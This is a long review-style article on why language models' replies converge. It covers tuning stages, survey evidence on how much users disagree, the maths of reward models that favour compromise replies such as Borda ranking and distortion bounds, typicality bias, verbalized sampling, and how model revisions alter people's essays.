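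For computer programs, the researchers compared the structure of the code instead of looking for exact matches. Two Gemma models varied less than human programmers and two Qwen models varied more, with typical ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. The Qwen models' extra variety may come partly from errors. The human programs had all passed a test, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so a model could gain variety by writing programs that did the wrong thing.

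The method can work in both directions because the gap between a model's chance of a match and people's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model that has learned how people's answers are distributed must therefore also have learned how much they vary. But a model can learn how much answers vary without learning how they are distributed. If people split 70 to 30 on a question and a model splits 30 to 70, its answers vary exactly as much as people's, but most of them give the minority opinion.

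This is the best evidence that instruction tuning does not inherently narrow a model. It also conflicts with the view of Fortier and colleagues, who doubt that more varied instruction data would do much to reduce sameness. They based this on adding single metaphors, whereas Skobelev and colleagues added thousands of human answers and measured the improvement. But survey answers are easy to collect in bulk. To do the same for condolence notes, developers would need notes from many different people for similar situations, and the model would still have no information about which users wanted a prayer.

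### From open checkpoints to deployed models

Several of these findings are compatible. A base model can lean towards certain answers, instruction tuning can turn one of those leanings into a default, and enough unusual data can add a new habit. Researchers still disagree about which stage matters most. Parikh's results point to instruction tuning, but he cites Liu, who traces the loss of variety to preference tuning.

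Part of this disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In the Tülu 3 8B models, preference tuning did not make one-word answers more conventional. But when Fortier and colleagues collected longer replies from two models in the Tülu 3 family, average similarity rose from 0.71 and 0.73 after instruction tuning to 0.80 and 0.82 after preference tuning. The scores after instruction tuning are close to those Schaeffer and colleagues found for replies with different ideas. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the longer replies had hardly converged until preference tuning, contrary to Fortier and colleagues' conclusion. Preference tuning may therefore make longer replies more alike without making one-word answers more conventional, probably in part because raters prefer typical text.

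The evidence about training stages comes almost entirely from the Olmo and Tülu families, mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The leading companies do not publish their checkpoints or training data, so nobody outside can repeat these experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Experiments on the open models can show that a mechanism exists and what kind of data triggers it, but not which stage did most to shape a particular commercial model.

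The same model can give more conventional answers in a product than in a laboratory. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among those of all the other models, in bits, where each extra bit means half as likely. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 when he ran it himself and 1.90 through a commercial service, so its answers there were about three times as likely. Of 25 deployed models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

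Two deployed DeepSeek chat models, V3-0324 and V3.2, offer a natural experiment because they descend from the same base model but had different later training. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. Much of the gap came from how widely V3.2 sampled, since the scores moved closer together when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer. But the two models' most common answers still differed in 40 categories, so what a developer does after the base stage can change both how often a deployed model repeats an answer and which answer it repeats.

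## How much users disagree about good replies

A narrow default voice is a bad fit only for people who want something else, so it matters how many of them there are. If everyone wanted the same condolence note, for example, a model that wrote only that note would suit them all. The best evidence on how much people disagree comes from studies in which they compare several replies to the same request.

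People may disagree about values (such as whether a note should contain a prayer), style (such as its length or warmth), or quality (such as whether it is well written). When they disagree about quality, some of them may have missed a mistake or a cliché, but people who want a prayer aren't wrong to want one.

### What most people agree on

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. Before talking to any models, participants used sliders to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, and most people scored them highly. Value alignment averaged only 54, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26, so about a sixth of people scored it below 28 and another sixth above 80.

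People who agree on such general qualities can still disagree about actual replies. Anna and Tomasz could both give helpfulness a score of 90 but want different notes. Kirk and colleagues also found that these scores correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring a reply.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts whose ideal reply might be a matter of opinion. It then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of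 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This suggests broad support for OpenAI's principles, but it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of people are content with the default voice, since someone can prefer one reply to another and dislike both. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so it might have agreed with people whatever the Model Spec said. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. It also says that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

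### Disagreement over values

The largest survey of this kind, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and showed each person 20 of them, with four replies to each. One reply was the default from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced.

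Most of the prompts used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each scale.

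In every country, the averages clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched 41 per cent of human preference scores, which is the share of people who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. The other 59 per cent scored lower than every model on at least one scale, but they would not necessarily have disliked the models' replies.

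These results show one large cluster around "balanced", rather than the separate clusters with a gap between them that Gârbacea describes. A model at the mean would therefore suit many people, and the models' main fault was that they were not at the mean. But averaging over prompts can hide strong preferences. For example, someone who wants a prayer in a condolence note and no religion in a travel guide would come out as balanced.

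The main results leave out every choice of the default Llama reply, so they don't measure how many people were happy with it. The averages also rest on few choices. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts used the two scales, or seven per scale if the researchers split them evenly. A person who picked at random among the three other replies would have an average with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and a group of such people would still fall into all four combinations. Most people presumably did not pick at random, but the spread overstates how much their lasting values differ. A stronger test would check whether the same people lean the same way on two separate sets of prompts.

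How much people disagree also depends on the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, on average 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply with traditional values and 30 per cent contained one with survival values. When they used a single prompt to ask for four replies with diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. Studies that use ordinary model replies may therefore understate disagreement, while those that pick replies from opposite ends of a scale may exaggerate how much disagreement matters in everyday use.

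The choice of replies also affects what a model can learn. Fine-tuning on preferences between ordinary replies hardly moved models towards any of the four values. When models were fine-tuned on preferences between the more varied replies, a model judge chose them over the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement over a single request.

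Unlike rankings, written criteria can show why people disagree. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published criteria that the participants in OpenAI's survey had written and rated for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context, so no reply could fully satisfy both. Hitzig and colleagues list similar conflicts over whether to take a stance or stay balanced, refuse or engage, and be warm or direct.

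### Disagreement over style

Warmth and directness are partly matters of style, and people disagree about other aspects of style too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets by cause. Raters as a group tend to favour longer replies, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. They also disagreed about how to organise a reply, matters of personal taste, and refusals, including which of two refusals was better. These examples don't show how often people disagree, because the paper selected only cases of disagreement.

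Kirk and colleagues measured some effects of style in the second part of their study. Participants chose their own subjects, and up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. People rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Longer replies, numbered lists and a closing question raised the average score, while line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" lowered it. Together, these features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

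Style may still matter to users, because this calculation gives each feature a single average effect. If a numbered list adds ten points for half of all users and subtracts ten for the other half, its average effect is zero, even though every user cares about it. The researchers had also told the models to limit replies to 50 words, which left little room for differences in length.

### Different favourites, similar ratings

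Jiang and colleagues' study of repetition between models also collected many judgements of the same replies. They recruited 2,296 people whose first language was English, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada. For each of 50 open-ended requests, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of replies. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

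People often disagreed about which reply was better. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options, from "much better" to "much worse". Jiang and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all options)

Here p is the share of people who chose an option. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and higher if the votes are spread out, but it ignores how far apart the options are. If 13 people say the first reply is slightly better and 12 say it is much better, the entropy is about 1. It is also about 1 if 13 people say the first is much better and 12 say the second is. High entropy can therefore mean that people disagree about which reply is better, or only about how much better it is.

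Competing replies often received similar average ratings. Everyone may have found both replies good and only slightly preferred one, in which case a single default would do little harm. Or half the raters may have loved one reply and disliked the other, while the other half felt the opposite. Both patterns can produce similar averages, so only individual ratings can show whether people were badly served.

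In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected from a representative American sample, the most popular model received the highest rating only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. However, a model that lost by one point on a 100-point scale might still have satisfied the user. A person might also prefer one model for recipes and another for politics, so some of the variation in first choices may be within one person rather than between people.

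People still disagreed about which replies were good when several of them asked nearly the same thing, so differences in subject matter are less likely to explain all the disagreement. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants were among those who asked some version of "Does God exist?"

### Does a person's background predict their taste?

Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of preferences in all five countries, which suggests that a separate default for each country would still leave much of the problem unsolved.

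Groups have different favourites on average. In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, one version of Llama ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some models also did well in conversations about controversial topics and badly in ordinary ones, while others did the reverse. But rankings also varied greatly between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain part of the regional differences.

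*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares age, ethnic and political groups using HUMAINE, a collection of votes on pairs of models. Age mattered most, with a model's rank within an age group differing from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people. People aged 55 and over also declared more ties than those under 35 (12.5 per cent of comparisons against 9.7 per cent). *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the same data, reports 174,000 votes on 33 models, so a shift of 2.8 places is noticeable but leaves much of the order intact.

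Even a large difference in a model's rank between groups may be a poor predictor of one person's preference. Suppose 55 per cent of older people prefer model A to model B, and 55 per cent of younger people prefer B. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders, but a guess based on a person's age would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

Hitzig and colleagues found that a crowd's preferences are easier to predict than an individual's. They used the written criteria to score new replies to 140 prompts and had 982 people rank those replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the order of replies in the pooled ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Large differences in taste would produce such a gap, but so would careless answers, because pooling cancels them out. The gap therefore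 doesn't show how much of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

### Many small preferences

The more traits a default style has, the fewer users are content with all of them. If 70 per cent of users are content with each of five independent traits, such as length and warmth, about 17 per cent are content with all five. With ten such traits, the share falls to about 3 per cent.

The same effect appears in body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, a study of clothing sizes for the US Air Force, Daniels (1952) searched among 4,063 airmen for men who were near the average on all of ten body dimensions. He defined "near" as within about 0.3 standard deviations of the average, a range meant to include the middle 25 to 30 per cent of men on each dimension. He first kept the men of roughly average height, then those who also had a roughly average chest, and so on.

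The table shows how many men were left after each step. The last column shows how many would have been left if the dimensions were independent, based on the number of men Daniels lists as near average on each one.

| Dimension added | Men left | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
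| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated, so a man with an average chest is more likely than others to have an average waist. That is why 28 men were left after five steps instead of the 6 expected if the measurements were independent. Even so, nobody was near average on all ten measurements. Daniels concluded that the average man is "a very rare specimen and very hard to fit".

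Daniels's result applies only partly to chatbots. He counted a man as average on a dimension only if his measurement fell within a fairly narrow range, whereas the example above assumes that 70 per cent of users are content with each trait. His result shows that people who are typical in every way can be very rare even when traits are correlated, but not how many users a default voice suits.

Correlation could change that number a lot. Suppose half of users are easy-going, with a 90 per cent chance of being content with each trait, and half are fussy, with a 50 per cent chance. Overall, 70 per cent are still content with each trait, but about 31 per cent are content with all five and 17 per cent with all ten. If the same 70 per cent of people were content with every trait, the share content with all of them would stay at 70 per cent however many traits there were.

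A reply may also be good enough if it falls short on only one trait. If the five traits are independent and users don't mind a fault in one of them, the share who are satisfied rises from 17 to 53 per cent. Someone who finds a note slightly too long can cut a sentence, though a missing prayer may matter more. The number of traits is also partly arbitrary, since "tone" can be counted as one trait or split into warmth, formality and humour.

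Finally, careless ratings can look like disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreements that reflect people's beliefs and experience from noise caused by inattention, unclear instructions and errors. Suppose everyone is content with the default on all five traits but answers yes or no at random 30 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers will be wrong, so 15 per cent of people will seem discontented with each trait. If the errors are independent, only 44 per cent will seem content with all five.

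Researchers can estimate this noise by asking people to judge the same replies again later. If Tomasz chooses the prayer both times, his choice is probably not an accident. Written reasons also help, and Community Alignment includes them for 44 per cent of its comparisons. Someone who writes that an answer about Senegal should cover Islam was not clicking at random, so noise can't account for all the disagreement in these studies.

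## What happens when one model learns from many people's preferences

Raters disagree, but a reward model gives each reply a single score. Depending on which replies the raters compare, the top score can go to a reply that suits the majority or to one that no rater likes best.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choices. If replies A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

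P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chance that a rater picks one reply over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance, and if they differ by ln 2 (about 0.69), the reply with the higher reward has a two in three chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

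The three equal groups of raters with the tastes of Anna, Tomasz and Mei each have a favourite condolence note: X, Y and Z, respectively. Every group ranks the all-purpose paragraph, M, second and is indifferent between the other two notes. M therefore wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of X, Y and Z, which tie with one another. A reward of ln 2 for M and 0 for X, Y and Z reproduces all these rates exactly.

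These rewards describe a person who likes M best and doesn't care which of the others comes second. None of the raters has those preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical user" for the person a reward model describes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, or average win rate. This ranking also puts M first.

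The proof uses two facts. First, at the best fit, the number of wins predicted from the rewards equals the actual number for each reply, because otherwise raising or lowering that reply's reward would improve the fit. Second, a reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins than one with a lower reward, because the formula gives it a better chance against every opponent they share and a better than even chance against the lower-scoring reply. Ranking the replies by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

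### From a small lead to nearly every reply

A reward gap of ln 2 is modest, and what becomes of it depends on the optimisation pressure, β. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the probability of each reply is proportional to

base model's probability × exp(β × reward)

With a gap of ln 2, the last factor is 2^β for M and 1 for each of the others. If the base model writes all four notes equally often, M's share is 2^β / (2^β + 3). For comparison, the table also includes a simpler case in which raters choose between two replies and 60 per cent prefer the first, which gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

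| β | Share of M, the compromise | Share of the reply that 60 per cent prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference tuning) | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 91% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 98% |

At β = 1 the second model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. Stronger pressure exaggerates the split, amplifying small majorities as Dierking and colleagues warn. These values of β are only illustrations, because a given β has a larger effect when rewards are on a larger scale, and real training may stop well short of the optimum.

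By β = 10 the two models are almost equally repetitive, but the first gives everyone their second choice, while the second gives 60 per cent of users exactly what they wanted.

Without M, the three special notes would have equal rewards, and the model would write each a third of the time however large β was. Adding M, a note that everybody finds acceptable, is enough to make the model almost stop writing the other three.

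### When the compromise beats the majority

The majority's preferred answer can get a higher reward than a compromise. In Gârbacea's example, 60 per cent of raters want a direct answer and 40 per cent want caveats. If developers add a lightly hedged answer that both groups rank second, 60 per cent of raters still prefer the direct answer to either alternative, and it gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case that goes the other way. Its numbers could describe three answers to such a question:

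- A direct answer is worth 10 to 60 per cent of raters and nothing to the rest.
- A hedged answer is worth 3 to 90 per cent of raters and 1 to the rest, who are among those who get nothing from the direct answer.
- A vague answer is worth 2 to everyone.

The direct answer beats either of the others 60 per cent of the time and has by far the highest average value. But the hedged answer ranks first because it beats the vague one 90 per cent of the time, so it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average. At β = 10 and with a uniform base, the hedged answer would make up about 81 per cent of replies. If developers removed the vague answer, which hardly anyone wants, the direct answer would rank first.

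The choice of replies to compare can therefore decide whether training produces a majority view or a compromise. Including dull replies raises the compromise's score because it beats them easily. In the example with M, however, the rewards match every win rate exactly, so comparing some pairs more often than others would not change them.

### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college to illustrate a further problem. The company behind it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose advice they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

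Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 per cent of customers and raises it by ten points for the other 20 per cent. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but the response with the information loses 80 per cent of comparisons.

More comparisons would not help, because none of them records how strongly a rater prefers one note to another. With the ratings used earlier (9 out of 10 for a favourite note, 7 for M and 4 for the other two), M deserves first place, since the special notes average about 5.7. If M's score were 5 instead, every rater would still make the same choices and the reward model would still put M first, although M would have the lowest average of the four. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from such choices, even with unlimited data.

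They also proved that pooled comparisons do rank replies by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent from reply to reply and equally spread out for each. Roughly, this means all replies must be equally divisive. That may hold for two versions of a recipe that differ only in clarity, but it fails for a prayer and an all-purpose paragraph, since the prayer divides people much more.

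Gölz and colleagues asked how far average satisfaction could fall. They assumed that people choose more consistently when they care more, so comparisons carry some information about how strong preferences are. They measured satisfaction from 0 to 1 and gave raters a sharpness s (called β in their paper, but unrelated to optimisation pressure). At s = 5, a rater picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction a model could achieve divided by what the trained model achieves, in the worst case.

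If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

which is about 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. The proof uses a population much like the Pell Grant customers. A small minority cares intensely about one reply, and the majority has a faint preference for all the others. The sizes of the two groups balance so that every reply wins half its comparisons, and nothing in the data points to the reply that matters.

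Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of RLHF without a penalty for leaving the base model can't exceed the square of that formula, or about 6.4 at s = 5. DPO has the same limits in their analysis. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with s. Their example has three replies, including a popular one that the base model almost never writes. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular reply, so the fitted reward is accurate about it but can put the other two in the wrong order. The penalty then keeps the model from writing the popular reply, which leaves only the two in the wrong order.

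That example works only if the compared replies are very different from what the base model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the replies come from the base model itself. All these figures also describe populations constructed as worst cases, so they limit how much satisfaction users could lose but don't measure how much real users do lose.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best guarantee for average satisfaction that the first formula allows. It looks for a mix of replies that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix. In the example with direct, hedged and vague answers, it would choose the direct one. In the condolence example, it would choose M every time because M beats each of the other notes, so everyone would get their second choice.

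### Small groups and hidden wishes

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They showed that a model trained this way must serve a group less well than a model trained for that group alone could, and that the gap is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

If raters fall into two groups and the minority makes up 20 per cent of them, the pooled win rate for any pair of replies is an average that gives the majority's rate four times the weight of the minority's. The impossibility theorem shows that one model can't be ideal for two groups that want different things from the same prompt, but it doesn't show that either group finds the result poor.

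In experiments that give some idea of the size of the effect, they had GPT-4 play users from two groups with different preferences, trained one reward model on both groups' choices, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of the groups in training | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
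| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The groups are the same size in the first row. Once one group was twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices no better than chance. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 69 per cent in both the first and last rows, so a developer who looked only at that average would see no loss. Real groups are less uniform than users simulated by GPT-4, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

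Chakraborty and colleagues propose to group raters by their choices, fit a reward model for each group, and train the assistant to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. GPT-4 judged the resulting assistant better than the starting model 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. An assistant trained on a single reward from the 10-to-1 data won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent of the time. But the new method also produces one model with one default. If M is worth 7 to everyone, the worst-off group does best when the model always writes M. If M is worth only 5, an even mix of X, Y and Z serves all three groups better.

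A reward model can avoid pooling different preferences if the prompt indicates what the user wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues discovered this by accident, using a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of replies for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Most of the dangerous requests were in the second half, so the reward model learned to recognise them and apply the right standard to each prompt, rather than blending the two standards as the researchers had expected. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt would no longer indicate which one applied.

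Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences blurred the two standards. In tests on 187 prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply, a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 52.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

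Borda's rule therefore applies to preferences that can't be inferred from the prompt. If people who want a prayer tend to mention a parish or a priest, a single reward model can learn to score prayers highly for those prompts and not for others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also had a reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. The share of variation the model could explain fell from 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone to 53 per cent for the mixture. Developers could use a low figure to detect that their raters disagree about something the prompts don't reveal, but not to work out what any particular user wants.

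### A liking for familiar text

The narrowing described so far comes from disagreement among raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that training would narrow a model even if all raters had the same taste, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and they measure how typical a reply is by the probability that a base model gives it.

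One test of whether raters prefer typical text used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1 of getting the higher helpfulness rating, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality.

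A reply's quality depends on more than correctness, however. Clear, well-organised writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the apparent bias may be a sensible preference for better writing. This objection applies more strongly to another of their tests, which did not control for quality at all. In that test, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four datasets. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences in one of those datasets.

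Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × ln(base model's probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum makes the probability of each reply proportional to

(base model's probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours replies that were already common. For example, a base model might compare time to a river in 30 per cent of its metaphors and use ten other images in 7 per cent each. If all of them are equally good and αβ = 2, the exponent is 3 and the river's share rises to 89 per cent. The tuned model then mostly gives the base model's most common answer, regardless of what most raters would have chosen.

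The researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 by fitting it to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so these values don't belong in that exponent. The odds are easier to interpret. If a reward model learned the preference exactly, at β = 10 a reply one standard deviation more typical than another would have its relative odds multiplied by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward model would not fix this, because it would also learn the bias more accurately.

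The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always gives its most likely answer will tell the same joke each time it is asked for one, but its most likely list of five contains different jokes. The researchers tried this on several commercial and open models and measured the variety of the results as one minus their average cosine similarity, expressed as a percentage.

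| Task | One reply at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

A plain list accounts for more than half the gain on every task and almost nine tenths of it on jokes. For stories, human judges saw a clearer benefit from adding probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated stories written one at a time 2.74, stories from a plain list 2.76 and stories from a list with probabilities 3.06. Both kinds of list lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

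*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When the instruction was in the user's message, GPT-4o's first 50 answers covered 84 per cent of the possibilities if it was asked for probabilities and 90 per cent if it wasn't. When the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for a whole conversation, the figures were 69 and 68 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with probabilities in both cases. Asking for several answers at once clearly helps, but the evidence for adding probabilities is weaker.

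### When a compromise is the best answer

If a model knows nothing about the user and gets only one attempt, M may well be the right reply. If everyone would rate it 7, it has the highest average, and nobody receives a note they would rate 4. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when context is missing, provided that users can override it. But in their experiments, the harder they trained a model towards one side of a disagreement about values, the less able it became to take the other side on request, which casts doubt on whether users could override such a default.

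As with the stories, the case for M also weakens when people ask for more than one draft. If a model picks X, Y or Z at random each time, the better of two drafts scores about 6.8 on average and the best of three about 7.5, so random picking beats M once a user asks for three drafts. If the model writes all three notes in one response, every user gets a note that scores 9.

Dierking and colleagues propose a way to keep such variety. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear across a model's replies, and training then maximises reward while keeping the replies close to those proportions. Within each perspective, the model still favours the highest-reward replies. An even split between X, Y and Z would help users who ask for several drafts but hurt those who take the first one. Somebody also has to choose the proportions, and comparison data can't show whether the gain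 outweighs the loss, because it doesn't record whether M is worth 7 or 5.

Neither M nor a random mix is the best choice once the user gives a relevant detail. If Tomasz mentions that he knew the father from church, the paragraph is still worth 7 to him, but the prayer is worth 9.

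## People's own writing after a model has helped

A person who gives a model a draft provides a sample of their own writing, which most of the studies so far lacked. If Tomasz writes his own condolence note and asks a chatbot to tidy it, he can see whether the chatbot kept the prayer and whether the note still sounds like him. His draft isn't a perfect standard, since he asked for help and presumably wanted something to change. But researchers can check how closely the model's changes resemble the ones he would have made himself, and ask him whether he recognises the result as his own.

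### An essay on money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to generate any of it with the model. The other 27 were heavy users, who had the model write roughly 40 per cent or more of the text.

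Heavy users of the model rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without access to it did. The reported tests imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations for voice, which is very large, and about 0.5 for creativity. People who had access to the model but used it lightly or not at all gave about the same ratings as those without access.

The share of neutral essays was also 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, based on GPT-4o's judgement of whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The paper's "nearly 70%" is this relative increase, not the share of essays that changed sides. If the reported test (t = 2.44) compares the two shares directly, about 42 per cent of the essays by people who wrote alone were neutral (roughly 19 of 45), compared with about 71 per cent of those by heavy users (roughly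 19 of 27). With three fewer neutral essays among the heavy users, the increase would have been about 40 per cent, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Participants were randomly assigned to have the model or not, but those who had it chose how much to rely on it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to leave the essay to a model and to end up neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, so heavy users may well have differed from other people from the start. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, but the result about neutral essays compares only the heavy users with the control group.

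It is not very surprising that heavy users said their essays weren't in their own voice, since GPT-4o mini had largely written them. It is more surprising that they were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone, and found the writing about as much of a struggle. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference in satisfaction of up to half a standard deviation. Participants were also paid eight dollars to write for strangers, and a person who is content with such an essay in someone else's voice might feel differently about a condolence note.

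### One draft, two revisions

For a second comparison, Abdulhai and colleagues used opinion essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

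The researchers computed an embedding of every version of each essay and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in one shared direction, into a part of the map that contained no student's essay. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when told simply to revise the essay.

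The empty region on this map is outside the range of the 86 students' essays and far from where their own revisions took them. Other human writing might well fall there, such as a newspaper columnist's article about self-driving cars, since the map covers only these students and one topic.

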